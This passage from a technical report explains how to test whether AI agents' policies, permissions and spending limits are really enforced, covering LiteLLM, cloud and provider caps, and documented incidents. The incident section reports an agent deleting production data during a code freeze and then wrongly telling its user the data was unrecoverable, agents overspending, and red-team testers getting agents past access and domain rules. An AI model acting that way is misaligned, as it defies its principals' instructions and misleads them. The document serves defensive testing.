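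The shop can distinguish these cases by requesting a $501 refund on the test order during the trial. The refund will go through, but the count should rise by one if the policy forbids it and other policies permit it. The count may also be too low if AgentCore couldn't finish evaluating some requests, so the operator should check the separate figure for incomplete evaluations.

A count above zero doesn't necessarily mean the policy needs changing. If the policy would have blocked six refunds, and all six were for more than $500, it is working as the shop intended. Someone has to read the requests to find out whether they should have been blocked.

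This method works for policies that forbid, but not for a limit written as a permission. Suppose an active policy permits refunds of any amount, and the shop tries out a second policy that permits refunds under $500. The count stays at zero because the first policy already permits everything the second one does. Even if the shop promoted the second policy, the agent could still refund $5,000. To try out the $500 limit, the shop has to write a policy that forbids refunds of $500 or more.

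The shop should use the policy's own switch for a trial, because putting the whole engine into LOG_ONLY would also suspend the rules that already work. The $500 limit hardly needs a trial, because it is simple, the test with $499 and $501 covers it, and a person can issue any refund it wrongly refuses. A new agent also has no live traffic to learn from. The shop would do better to enforce the limit from the first day and use log-only mode for rules whose effects are harder to predict.

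Promotion takes effect within a few seconds, so a tester who requests a $501 refund straight after promoting the policy may see it succeed under the old setting. Waiting a minute before testing avoids this. The operator should repeat the test whenever someone changes the policy, the engine or the gateway.

### Kubernetes and Azure

Other platforms also separate a rule from the setting that puts it into effect, though in different ways. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, has admission policies that check requests to change what is running, so they matter for an agent that deploys software. According to the Kubernetes documentation on validating admission policies, a policy has no effect until the operator creates a binding, a separate object that connects the policy to the places where it applies.

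The binding also specifies what happens when a request breaks the rule. Deny refuses the request. Warn and Audit let it through, but Warn sends a warning to whoever made it and Audit adds a note to the audit log. Warn may be less useful with an agent than with a person, because the program that hosts the agent may not pass the warning to the model, and the model may carry on regardless. The same policy can have one binding that denies requests in a test area and another that only audits them in production, so the operator has to check the production binding.

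A Kubernetes policy also has a setting for what happens if the system can't evaluate the rule, for instance because of an error in its formula. By default Kubernetes rejects the request, but an operator can tell it to ignore such failures, in which case the request may go through. Refusal tests are safer in Kubernetes than at the shop's payment service because Kubernetes offers a dry run, which puts a request through the admission policies without carrying it out, so a failed test does no damage.

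Azure Policy controls which resources people and programs may create in Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's documentation, a definition contains the rule and its effect, and an assignment applies the definition to part of an organisation's cloud account. The effect may be to deny a request or only to audit it. The assignment has an enforcement mode, which can be Default or DoNotEnforce.

A reviewer can misread these settings in two ways. A definition with the effect "deny" blocks nothing if its assignment has the mode DoNotEnforce, although Azure still reports which resources break the rule. An assignment with the mode Default also blocks nothing if the definition's effect is "audit", because an audit rule only records violations. As with AgentCore, the operator has to read both the effect and the mode and then try a forbidden request.

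### When a coding agent can't fetch its rules

Some coding agents run on developers' computers and get their organisation's rules over the network. With Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, an administrator can set rules centrally, such as which commands the agent may not run, and the program fetches them from Anthropic's servers when it starts.

According to Anthropic's documentation, if the program fails to fetch the central rules, it uses a copy saved on the computer from an earlier session. If there is no saved copy, it starts without the rules by default. Even when the fetch succeeds, the first session on a new computer may begin a moment before the rules arrive.

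An administrator can choose a stricter setting that makes the program exit if it can't fetch current rules. Developers then can't use the agent during a network fault, which is the usual drawback of failing closed. The administrator can also install the rules as a file on each computer, so the program doesn't need the network to find them.

A refusal test on a developer's usual computer wouldn't reveal the problem, because that computer already has a saved copy of the policy. The tester needs a computer without a saved copy, such as a new one, with its connection to the settings server blocked. If the agent starts and carries out a harmless command that the policy forbids, enforcement depends on a successful download.

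## Platform documentation on what spending limits stop

The shop's $20 daily ceiling should be checked as carefully as its refund policy, because an agent may still be able to exceed a spending limit that the operator entered correctly. LiteLLM, one of the gateways Khan tested, is a useful example because its developers document many of the cases in which its budgets don't apply. LiteLLM holds the model provider's key and issues its own "virtual keys" to the programs that make calls.

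### A budget with no total to compare

An operator can cap total spending through the LiteLLM gateway with a single setting in its configuration file. The gateway enforces this global budget by comparing it with total spending so far, which it reads from a database. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, as it stood in November 2026, a gateway running without a database never loads that total. It logs one warning at startup, then skips the check and continues to serve requests past the limit.

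Budgets for individual keys fail more visibly without a database, because LiteLLM can't look up a virtual key and returns an error when an operator tries to use one. The global budget is easier to get wrong because the gateway still starts and answers calls, and its configuration file looks complete. A developer might leave out the database for a quick trial and later copy the same file to production.

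A database doesn't remove the problem entirely. Copies of the gateway share their running totals through Redis, a fast data store. If Redis restarts from an old snapshot, a total may be lower than the actual spending, and spending on a key can exceed its budget until the gateway corrects the figure. LiteLLM has a setting, off by default, that also checks the database and refuses a request if it can't confirm the total from either source.

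Anthropic made the same choice for its Claude apps gateway, which companies use to cap each developer's spending. If the database doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway lets the request through unless the operator has configured it to fail closed. A company with hundreds of developers may well prefer that default, but the shop can choose to fail closed because a person can take over the complaints.

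### Which budget applies to a key

LiteLLM has several layers of budget below the global one.

- A key budget covers everything spent with one virtual key.
- A team budget covers all the keys that belong to a team.
- A team-member budget covers one person's spending within a team.
- A personal budget covers a person's keys that belong to no team.
- A session budget covers one session of an agent registered with the gateway.

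LiteLLM doesn't apply a personal budget to a key that belongs to a team, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer at the shop has a personal budget of $20 a day and creates the refund agent's key under the support team so that her colleagues can manage it. She owns the key and her account shows a $20 budget, but that budget doesn't limit the agent's spending. If nobody has set a budget for the team, for her membership of it or for the key itself, only the global budget can stop the agent.

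LiteLLM's developers briefly changed this rule. Version 1.94.0 applied personal budgets to team keys too, so anyone who had used up a personal budget could no longer use a team key, even if the team had money left. They also couldn't open the dashboard properly, because it relies on a team key. The developers reversed the change in a patch release, according to LiteLLM's *v1.94.1*, although the main documentation dates the reversal to version 1.95.0. The shop can avoid depending on the rule by putting the $20 budget on the agent's key.

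Whoever sets the budget also has to choose its period. A LiteLLM budget with no period never resets, so an agent with a $20 budget would stop for good after spending it. A 24-hour budget resets at midnight UTC, which is 5 p.m. in California in summer. A shop there could therefore spend $40 in one local day, $20 before 5 p.m. and $20 after.

Session budgets limit how much one complaint can cost. The example in LiteLLM's documentation stops a session after 25 calls or $5. The shop could set the dollar limit at $1.80, the worst case it calculated for a run. Each call has to carry an identifier so that the gateway can match it to a session. If the host program starts a new session whenever it retries a complaint, the limits presumably reset with each retry.

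An old configuration file can also contain a limit that no longer works. LiteLLM once accepted a dollar amount called max_end_user_budget as the default cap for each customer. It no longer enforces that setting, and operators have to create a budget separately and reference it instead.

### Calls that a budget misses

Khan found that LiteLLM refused a call only after spending had passed the cap. According to the current documentation, LiteLLM reserves a call's maximum cost by default, so his result may not apply to newer versions. Operators can turn this off, which again lets simultaneous calls exceed the budget.

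Reservation doesn't cover every request, even when it is on. The gateway can't reserve a cost for image and audio services that have no price per token, so for these it checks only the spending already recorded. It also can't price a batch job in advance. In a batch job, a program submits a file of requests for the provider to process later, and the submission contains a reference to the file but not the prompts. LiteLLM records the cost when the batch finishes. The refund agent doesn't need batches because it answers customers one at a time, but an agent that summarised a month of complaints overnight might use them.

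A wrong price can make a budget ineffective. LiteLLM skips budget checks for any model with an input and output price of zero, so that programs can fall back on a free model when the budget runs out. If someone enters zeros for a model the provider charges for, the budget won't limit the agent's use of it. Anthropic's gateway avoids one version of this problem by pricing any model it doesn't recognise at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

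### The $50 budget and the $764.78 bill

Theory Delta's *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* (2026) describes a LiteLLM user who set a budget of $50 and spent $764.78 before anyone noticed. The unsigned article attributes the case to a fault report on LiteLLM's GitHub page (issue 12977).

Theory Delta lists the case under failures caused by simultaneous calls, in which one call overwrites another's addition to the running total. However, its description says only that the user connected through the AzureOpenAI client library, not how simultaneous calls were involved. The bill was 15 times the budget, so lost additions alone could explain it only if the gateway missed about 93% of the spending. A simpler explanation would be that the budget check never ran for those calls, but that is also a guess.

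It is also unclear whether the developers have fixed the fault. In March 2026, Theory Delta reported that a proposed fix for simultaneous calls was still awaiting approval. LiteLLM's reservations now address that kind of fault, but they wouldn't help if the user's calls had bypassed the budget check for some other reason. The case is some evidence that a LiteLLM budget has failed badly, but not evidence about whether any particular version is safe.

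Theory Delta also gives the example of a personal budget that didn't apply to team keys. It counts this as a fault, but LiteLLM documents it as the intended rule.

### What the providers' own limits stop

A model provider's own spending limit is a useful second safeguard because the provider can refuse calls whatever the gateway does, but an operator has to check that the limit actually blocks calls. In May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted OpenAI's statement, shown beside a project's monthly cap, that it would reject requests above the cap. OpenAI later replaced this with a budget that only sent alerts. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes setting a $1 budget on a test project and receiving a warning email while calls kept working. The user reports that OpenAI's support staff then confirmed that limits were for notification only and that the documentation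 was wrong. Another user, in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, reported spending $1,800 on a project with a $1,000 cap.

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company added blocking spending limits on 22 July 2026. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that the operator enters a monthly amount and then has to turn on a separate switch to enforce it. As with a policy in log-only mode, the amount alone doesn't show whether the limit will stop anything.

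The table compares this limit with those in Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. The AWS entry comes from a blog post by Torii, a software vendor, which is weaker evidence than a provider's own documentation.

| Limit | Blocks or notifies | What it covers | Delay | Who can raise it |
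|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spend alert | Notifies | A month's use by an organisation or project | Not stated | Does not apply, since nothing stops |
| OpenAI, hard limit | Blocks | A month's use by an organisation or project | Unspecified, with "slight" overspending | People with permission to manage the organisation's or project's settings |
| Anthropic, customer's own limit | Blocks | A month's use by an organisation or workspace | Not stated | The customer, up to the tier's cap |
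| Anthropic, tier cap | Blocks | A month's use by an organisation | Not stated | Anthropic, on request |
| Google, Gemini API project cap | Blocks | A month's use by a project | About 10 minutes | Project owners |
| Google Cloud, spend cap budget | Blocks | Use of an eligible service in a budget period, usually a month | Unconfirmed; uses estimated spending | Unconfirmed; administrators and project owners receive instructions for lifting it |
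| AWS, Bedrock | Blocks, by Torii's account | A single run | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

None of the monthly limits can replace the shop's daily ceiling of $20. Over thirty days that comes to $600, and an agent stuck in a loop could spend all of it on the first day. A monthly limit of $600 is still worth setting, because it applies even if the gateway fails or somebody calls the provider directly. Each provider's limit covers only its own services, as Torii points out, so the shop would need a limit with each provider if the refund agent used models from two.

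The spending caps providers assign are usually too high to protect a small operator. Anthropic's standard tiers cap spending at $500, $1,000 and $200,000 a month. Google's first paid tier had a $250 cap in June 2026, according to a copy of its billing terms published by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

A delay in enforcing a spending cap can cost more than expected. Suppose the refund agent always has eight calls running, and each takes ten seconds and costs $0.13. In the ten minutes before Google's cap takes effect, the agent can make 480 calls at a total cost of $62.40. Google charges the customer for spending during the delay.

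A spending limit may also miss some usage. Anthropic customers can divide their use among workspaces, each with its own limit. The default workspace's limit might not count or stop sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents. If the shop ran its refund agent this way, it would need to rely on the organisation's limit, which covers those sessions.

The agent's credentials could also let it remove the limit. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* describes a single request that anyone with an administrator's key can use to delete an organisation's hard limit. The permission check should therefore confirm that the agent has no such key, which it does not need to call a model.

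### Prepaid balances

Prepaid credit, which many operators treat as a ceiling, roughly limits what an agent can spend as long as nobody adds more. But OpenAI turns on automatic reloading by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing (*Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*), and Anthropic also offers automatic reloading.

Suppose the shop starts with $100 and tells OpenAI to restore that balance whenever it falls below $20. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and spends just over $80, OpenAI charges the card to bring the balance back to $100, and the loop continues. The balance no longer limits the spending, so only another limit or a declined card would stop it.

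The customer can set a monthly maximum for these reloads. If the shop sets it at $300, it can spend at most $400 that month, including the opening $100. Manual purchases don't count towards the maximum, so they would raise the total. OpenAI may also process some calls after the credit runs out, and it deducts their cost from the next purchase. It warns customers not to rely on the balance as an instant cutoff.

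The whole organisation shares the balance, so the refund agent could use up credit meant for the shop's other programs, and all of them would stop together.

A separate balance for each agent avoids this. Fireblocks, a company that stores and transfers digital currency, offers an agent that pays web services for individual requests. Each agent can have its own account, called a vault. Fireblocks states that "the agent enforces no spending limit of its own." It may check that the vault holds enough for a payment, but it will otherwise pay whatever the seller asks. The limits come from the vault's balance and the rules that Fireblocks applies before it signs a payment.

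If the refund agent's fraud-checking service charged this way, a vault with $8 would cover 20 lookups at $0.40 each, or just one if the seller raised the price to $8. To prevent the $8 charge, the shop would need a rule capping each payment, which Fireblocks recommends along with a cap per hour or day.

Fireblocks also recommends refilling the vault on a schedule. If the shop restores the vault to $8 every Monday, the agent can spend at most $8 between refills, however fast it spends. Refilling the vault whenever it is nearly empty sets no such limit, because an agent that spends faster gets refills more often.

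### Testing with a very small limit

The forum user with the $1 project found out cheaply that a limit had stopped working. The shop can test its own limit just as cheaply before release by sending calls with the agent's own key, through the route the agent will use. If other programs share the limit, the test will interrupt them too, so it is best to start with a limit that covers only the agent.

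1. Record the real limit and the spending so far in the current period. Set a temporary limit $0.50 above that spending.
2. Send ordinary calls one at a time until the platform refuses one. Decide in advance how many to send before giving up.
3. Move the temporary limit so that $0.50 is available again, and send eight calls at once.
4. Restore the real limit, read it back from the platform, and send one more call to confirm that the agent can work.

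Suppose each call costs $0.13 and could cost at most $0.15. In the second step, a gateway that reserves the maximum cost allows three calls and refuses the fourth, because the $0.39 already spent plus a $0.15 reservation would exceed the $0.50 limit. A gateway that counts only finished calls allows the fourth, which brings the total to $0.52, and refuses the fifth. An operator could easily miss this small difference.

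If all eight calls arrive before any finishes, the first gateway again allows three, costing $0.39, while the second allows all eight, costing $1.04. If the shop will run several copies of the gateway, the calls should be spread across all of them, since the copies may not share an accurate spending total.

The temporary limit shouldn't be so small that the gateway refuses the first call, because the test then wouldn't show whether it adds up the cost of successive calls. In a LiteLLM example with a budget of a ten-millionth of a dollar, the first call should succeed and the second should fail. A gateway that reserves budget before each call would refuse even the first, as Khan's library did at a very low cap. The first call would also be refused if the limit were below what the agent had already spent. In another LiteLLM example, a team member has spent $500 when an administrator sets a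 $100 budget, and the next request fails.

LiteLLM's developers use a similar method. An automated test in a 2025 copy of LiteLLM's code sends calls until the gateway refuses one, and fails if 50 go through. For the refund agent, 50 calls would cost at most $7.50. Testing Google's project cap takes longer because of the ten-minute delay. One call a minute for half an hour would cost about $3.90 and show when the cap takes effect.

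The tester has to read the error message, because a provider may also refuse calls that arrive too quickly. Eight simultaneous calls could easily cause this. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists separate codes for a project's limit, an organisation's limit, OpenAI's own usage limit and an empty credit balance. The test passes only if the code matches the limit under test. Anthropic returns status code 400 when a customer reaches a limit the customer set, and 429 when the customer reaches the tier's cap. The host program shouldn't keep retrying after either error, since calls will fail until the limit changes or resets.

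Reading back the restored limit guards against a typing mistake, such as $200 instead of $20. The final call checks that the platform has accepted the change. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user on Google's forum reports that the Gemini API had refused calls for about 15 hours, although the displayed cap was ¥20,000 and displayed spending was only ¥9,089. One user's report can't establish the cause, but a call right after restoring the limit would have revealed the problem.

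A daily budget also has to reset. In LiteLLM's 1.84 versions before *v1.84.4*, a fault made resets fail silently for keys created in the dashboard. It also briefly suspended enforcement each time the reset program ran. A tester can check for a failed reset by exhausting a key's budget and trying the key again in the next period. LiteLLM accepts budget periods as short as 30 seconds, so the test needn't take a day, though by default the gateway checks for resets only every ten minutes. These tests are worth repeating whenever the shop upgrades the gateway.

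## Incidents, an incident catalogue and surveys

Testing a limit costs a few dollars, but several operators learned what their settings enforced through incidents that cost them far more. In most of the cases below, someone had declared a rule or limit, or assumed one existed, but the environment enforced something weaker or nothing.

### A code freeze written in a chat

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes a working system, and told the agent in the chat to change nothing without his permission.

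The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so the agent could still change and delete data in the live production database. During the freeze, it ran a command that deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by rolling the database back.

The basic facts are unusually well supported. Lemkin published his exchanges with the agent as they happened, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. He called this unacceptable and said that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, also lists the case. The agent's explanation that it had panicked deserves less weight, because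 a language model can write a plausible reason for anything it has done.

The permission check would have shown that the agent could delete production data from its development session. A tester could create an empty table in the production database and then try to delete it from that session. If the deletion worked, no wording of the freeze would have protected the real records.

### Keys that reached further than the task

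InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that AWS charged a three-person agency $14,000 for a single day, when the agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month. The agency had experimented with a chatbot on Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to language models. It had intended to use Haiku, Anthropic's small and cheap model, and expected a bill of less than $100.

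The chatbot used the agency's existing access keys, which had full access to Bedrock. In 2025, AWS had removed a switch that kept models off until a customer enabled them, so the keys could call every model Bedrock offered, including the most expensive Claude models. Attackers obtained the keys and used them to call those models.

Here the task needed only one model, but the effective permissions covered all of them. An operator could have seen this by looking up what the keys allowed, and confirmed it by sending one short request to a large model with the chatbot's key. InfoQ says that existing controls would have reduced the incident to a blocked call. That seems too optimistic, since a thief with a key limited to Haiku can still call Haiku repeatedly. The narrower key would have made the theft cheaper, but only a spending limit would have capped the cost.

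A check made before release is less likely to catch a second group of cases, in which keys gained permissions afterwards. Westfield's *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026) summarises reports by The Register, a technology news site, about developers who had created Google keys for showing maps on their websites. Google had instructed them to place these keys in public view. It later extended the keys to work for Gemini, its family of language models, without clearly disclosing the change. Strangers then used the keys. Rod Danan, who runs a company that helps people prepare for job interviews, said that his bill reached $10,138 in about 30 minutes.

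The developers had changed nothing, so an operator who repeats the permission check only after editing the agent would have missed this. The check would also have to run on a schedule. For a map key, it could be a single Gemini request that Google should refuse.

Another of the developers, Isuru Fonseka, woke up to charges of about A$17,000 although he believed he had a $250 spending cap. According to AIChief, which also summarises the reports, Google's systems had moved both men to higher billing tiers based on their account history, which raised their effective spending limits without their knowledge. Google's first paid tier has a $250 cap, so Fonseka was probably relying on a limit that Google had set and could raise, not one he had set himself. He would have learned this from the cost check if he had asked who could change the limit.

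Danan's bill grew by about $340 a minute. Google's project cap for Gemini takes about ten minutes to take effect, so he could have lost another $3,400 even with a working cap.

In these cases, keys were stolen or exposed, and none of the victims' agents misbehaved. The cases still matter to someone releasing an agent, because the agent's host program holds the same kind of keys and the owner of the keys is billed for their use. Charges can also build up for much longer than a day. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, someone misused a model key belonging to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits used would have been worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day.

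### Five large servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the techniques that connect the internet's larger networks. In May 2026 an agent asked to join it. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the agent's first message. The agent said that its user wanted an index of the network and had given it an AWS key that would expire the following week. It also said that its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories, the shared folders in which DN42 keeps its registrations.

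The operator had declared a deadline and a rule about repositories. The AWS key, by InfoQ's account, gave full access, and nothing in the environment limited what the agent could buy. The agent decided that the job required five servers with 48 processor cores each, plus other services to distribute the traffic. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, each time duplicating the whole arrangement. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42's members estimated that a rented server at $5 a month could have done the work.

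The permission check would have been enough here, because a scan of a hobby network needs one small server and the key allowed the agent to create any number of servers of any size. The expiry date limited the agent's authority only loosely. At the same rate of spending, a key that lasted a week would have allowed a bill of about $45,000.

The cost check would have shown a second gap, but only if the tester waited long enough. AWS's billing data can lag behind actual use by up to 24 hours, and its budgets rely on that data. The agent was spending around $270 an hour on average, so it would have passed a $20 budget in about five minutes, and the budget might not have reacted until the next day. A tester who set a small budget, started a small server and watched for an hour would not learn whether the budget worked.

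Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the agency's $14,000 bill, recommends account-wide rules that refuse large servers, because an agent that can launch only small ones "caps its own damage". Such a rule would have helped with the size of this agent's servers but not with the repeated templates. Enough small servers also add up to a large bill, so the rule needs to limit their number too.

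The account of this case is detailed, but the evidence for it is limited. Lan Tian took part in the network but did not run the agent. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, points out that reading the original request requires a sign-in and that the message reporting the bill is missing from the mailing list's public archive. Outsiders therefore can't check either record. The reports of the bill and the reduction both come from the operator, who blamed repeated deployments of one template. That explanation is plausible because such deployments are a common cause of duplicates, but nobody has published the invoice.

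### The accounting agent

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports a case from Google's security company Mandiant. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. The loop ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions in progress.

Churchill (2026) reports in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* that an unnamed financial-services company had set up the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and had given it read and write access to the internal billing databases. The incident involved no attacker. It began when the agent came upon a corrupted empty value and the tool that should have formatted the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and no component stopped it in time.

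The declared task was to reconcile a ledger, and neither account mentions a spending limit, declared or enforced. If there was none, the cost check would have shown this, because the operator would have had no ceiling to test. The permission check should also have led the operator to ask whether the agent needed to apply corrections itself. An agent that only proposed corrections for someone else to apply could have wasted the same money, but it could not have disrupted live transactions directly.

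The bill works out to about $3.30 a call, five times the highest possible cost of a call in the refund agent's example. At that example's prices, a call would need about a million tokens of input to cost that much. Perhaps the agent used a more expensive model and sent it a lot of text, or perhaps many of the calls went to some other paid service. It isn't clear from the published accounts which happened. The difference matters for the remedy, because a gateway that counts only model calls would have missed charges from other services.

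The agent made more than four calls a second, which suggests that many ran at once. If each took 30 seconds, about 125 were in progress at any moment. A gateway that counted only finished calls would have let all of those through after the cap was reached, at a cost of around $400. That overshoot is large compared with those in Khan's experiments but trivial beside $50,000. An email alert would have allowed much more spending, about $12,500 if somebody had taken 15 minutes to read it and stop the agent.

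Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, argues that adversarial testing could not have caught the fault because there was no adversary. That is true of tests that imitate attackers, but a rehearsal in which testers deliberately made the formatting tool fail might well have caught it, even if they did not know the particular corrupted value in advance.

### Overruns that nobody noticed

The accounting agent's bill grew too fast for anyone to react, but other overruns grew slowly over several days, and someone could have stopped them on any of those days.

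In *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026), technology editor Reed Albergotti describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, bought just under $500 of credit while working on his project. He had used Codex for months at low cost before asking it to revive an ambitious project. The agent then reviewed the same data over and over on a computer he had left at home. He had never limited how often it could buy more credit, and it bought $5 at a time, more than 20 times on some days. OpenAI gave no refund.

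Albergotti had declared no limit, and the account's automatic top-ups removed the limit a prepaid balance would have set. The cost check would have covered what happens when the credit runs out. Small charges also make poor alerts, because a $5 payment looks like ordinary use, and his total was made up of about a hundred of them.

A large company can overlook much larger sums. Jacobs, in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, relays a Financial Times report on internal discussions at Amazon. One project, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings, cost $1.8 million and failed. It exceeded its budget by 860%, and nobody noticed the overspending for five months. An auditing tool had about $541,000 in unexpected costs. A delivery project ran up an additional $134,000, which took more than two weeks to catch.

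An overrun of 860% implies an original budget of about $190,000. If the project spent its money evenly over the five months, it passed that budget in the third week. Evidently the budget was a planning figure and no component refused calls when spending reached it, so the cost check would have found a budget without enforcement.

Amazon replied that the newspaper had picked small, isolated examples that don't reflect how its teams use AI. In the reply that Jacobs quotes, Amazon didn't dispute the sums. The author-matching system may not have been an agent, because a program can overspend without making any decisions, for example by sending a million product listings to a model in a fixed order.

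### Rules that did not cover the agent

Policies that fail to take effect are less often visible to the public than bills are, because a forbidden action that succeeds often looks like normal work. Some of the best evidence comes from testers a company has hired to look for such failures.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes assessments of its clients' AI systems during 2025. In several, the testers got an agent to retrieve information or carry out tasks that should have been impossible. One client let people open certain data only from a company device, but the testers reached the data through the agent without meeting that condition. The system probably applied the rule to whatever opened the data, which was now the agent's server instead of the person's laptop.

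The policy check would have shown this only if the refusal test went through the agent. Testers check the shop's $500 limit by sending requests straight to the gateway, but to check a rule about who is asking, a tester has to put the question to the agent from a personal laptop, because the fault lies in how the agent passes requests on.

Help Net Security describes another assessment, of an assistant that managed a company's code. The company allowed it to exchange data only with approved internet domains, including GitHub. The testers got the assistant to copy sensitive internal code to a GitHub account outside the company. The company had presumably assumed that traffic to GitHub would go only to its own account, but anyone can open an account there.

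The domain rule was active, and a test of whether it blocked an unapproved domain would have passed. But the rule also permitted something its writers didn't intend, just as an OAuth scope for sending email permits any recipient. A better pair of tests would be to send a dummy file to the company's account, which should work, and to a stranger's account on the same domain, which should fail.

Even people who study the problem can write down a limit and forget to enforce it. Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose formula for the maximum number of attempts in a run appeared earlier, applied their measurements to their own work. Six times they found a bound that they had declared in a readable place but enforced nowhere. One of these was among the assumptions of a result they had set out to prove.

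### The incidents side by side

| Case | What somebody had declared or assumed | What the environment enforced | Result | Check that would have shown the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent | No changes during a code freeze | Nothing; the agent could delete production data | Loss of live records, later restored | Permissions |
| Agency's chatbot keys | Use of one cheap model | Access to every model | $14,000 in a day | Permissions, then cost |
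| Google map keys | Use for maps; in one case a $250 cap | Access to Gemini; a cap that Google had raised | $10,138 and about A$17,000 | Permissions, repeated on a schedule; cost |
| DN42 agent | A scan of a hobby network | An expiry date, but no limit on servers | $6,531.30, reduced to $1,894 | Permissions; cost |
| Accounting agent | Reconciling a ledger | No effective limit on calls | About $50,000 and disrupted transactions | Cost; permissions for the disruption |
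| Albergotti's Codex agent | No limit set | Automatic purchases of credit | Just under $500 | Cost |
| Amazon's author matching | A budget of about $190,000 | Nothing that stopped spending | $1.8 million | Cost |
| Data behind a device rule | Access from company devices only | The rule did not hold for requests through the agent | Testers reached the data | Policies |
| Code assistant | Data goes only to approved domains | Any account on an approved domain | Testers copied internal code | Policies |

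The last column relies on hindsight, since the right test is easy to choose once the fault is known. Beforehand, an operator would have had many settings to examine and no reason to suspect the one at fault. Still, finding most of the gaps required only looking up what a key allowed or asking what would happen when spending reached a certain figure.

One documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, and often how it happens. In the Replit case, an agent carried out a destructive command after its user had told it not to. In the DN42 case, if the operator's account is right, an agent spent hundreds of times what its task needed without anyone attacking it. Neither case can be used to estimate how often such failures occur, because nobody has counted the coding agents that obeyed a code freeze or the cloud agents that rented one small server and stopped.

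The published cases are not typical either. A $14,000 bill is more likely to be reported than a $14 one. Companies have reasons to keep their losses quiet, and companies that sell cost controls have reasons to publicize other companies' losses. The several accounts of the $50,000 case all trace back to one Mandiant report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Alongside the budget library described earlier, Khan built a catalogue of overspending by agents from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report software faults. It contains 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to early 2026, drawn from 21 frameworks for building agents. Each entry includes a quotation from a user or developer, and some give the amount lost.

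The selection went as follows.

1. Khan started from GitHub projects for building agents that had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, in January 2026.
2. He kept those that offered some budget or token limit, or that had an issue with runaway spending in its title.
3. He searched their issues for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". In the first batch a language model filtered about 950 results before he read them. In the second he searched by hand.
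4. Of 167 candidates recorded in the full survey, he kept 110 that described a loss, a specific mechanism, or a developer's acknowledgement of the problem.

Only 63 of the 110 are reports of actual overruns. In another 28, a framework's developers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. Of the rest, 14 are requests for such a control and 5 are borderline.

A second person then labelled the entries without seeing Khan's labels. The four labels were a fault since fixed, a fault not yet fixed, a developer's statement about the general problem, and a request for a feature. The two raters labelled 113 items, including some whose entry numbers later changed, and agreed on 101 (89.4%).

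Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people assigning labels at random in the observed proportions would agree on about 35% of items. Kappa is therefore (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.84, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters had most trouble distinguishing unfixed faults from requests. For example, an issue titled "Can we control X?" could be either.

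This result supports the labels more than the number 63. Khan explains that the division into 63, 28, 14 and 5 is a separate, coarser grouping that readers can't reproduce by filtering one column of the published data. He also warns that the boundary between an overrun and a feature request depends partly on convention. A different reader might have confirmed somewhat more or fewer than 63.

### What the raters could tell apart

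Khan also sorted the 110 entries into eight groups by cause. The largest group, with 27 entries from 12 frameworks, consists of retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step. Other causes include text that accumulates from turn to turn, missing budget controls, and sub-agents that multiply the work. But when the second rater sorted the same entries independently, agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.44).

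Agreement was higher for two groups. The first has 22 entries about difficulty seeing the cost, with a kappa of 0.78. An operator can set a correct cap and still overspend if the cost figure the cap uses is wrong or missing. The second has six entries about images and other non-text material, with a kappa of 0.65. In one entry, a program wrote out a single image as text, which exceeded the model's input limit 31 times over.

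The trouble with the other groups is probably that one overrun can have several causes. An agent that retries a failing step also accumulates text with each attempt, and it can keep going because nobody set a budget. Choosing one of these as the cause is partly subjective, so the catalogue is better used as a list of things to test than as a ranking of what goes wrong most often. For example, a tester could send the refund agent a very large photograph of a broken kettle and compare the gateway's estimate with the provider's charge.

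Most of the sums are modest. The largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150 from one user, makes up most of the total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because of a fault in how it shortened long conversations. In one of the more extreme entries, a component for monitoring an agent used up to two million tokens in a single call. Cost controls that cover only the agent's own calls would not count those tokens.

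### Why the catalogue gives no rate

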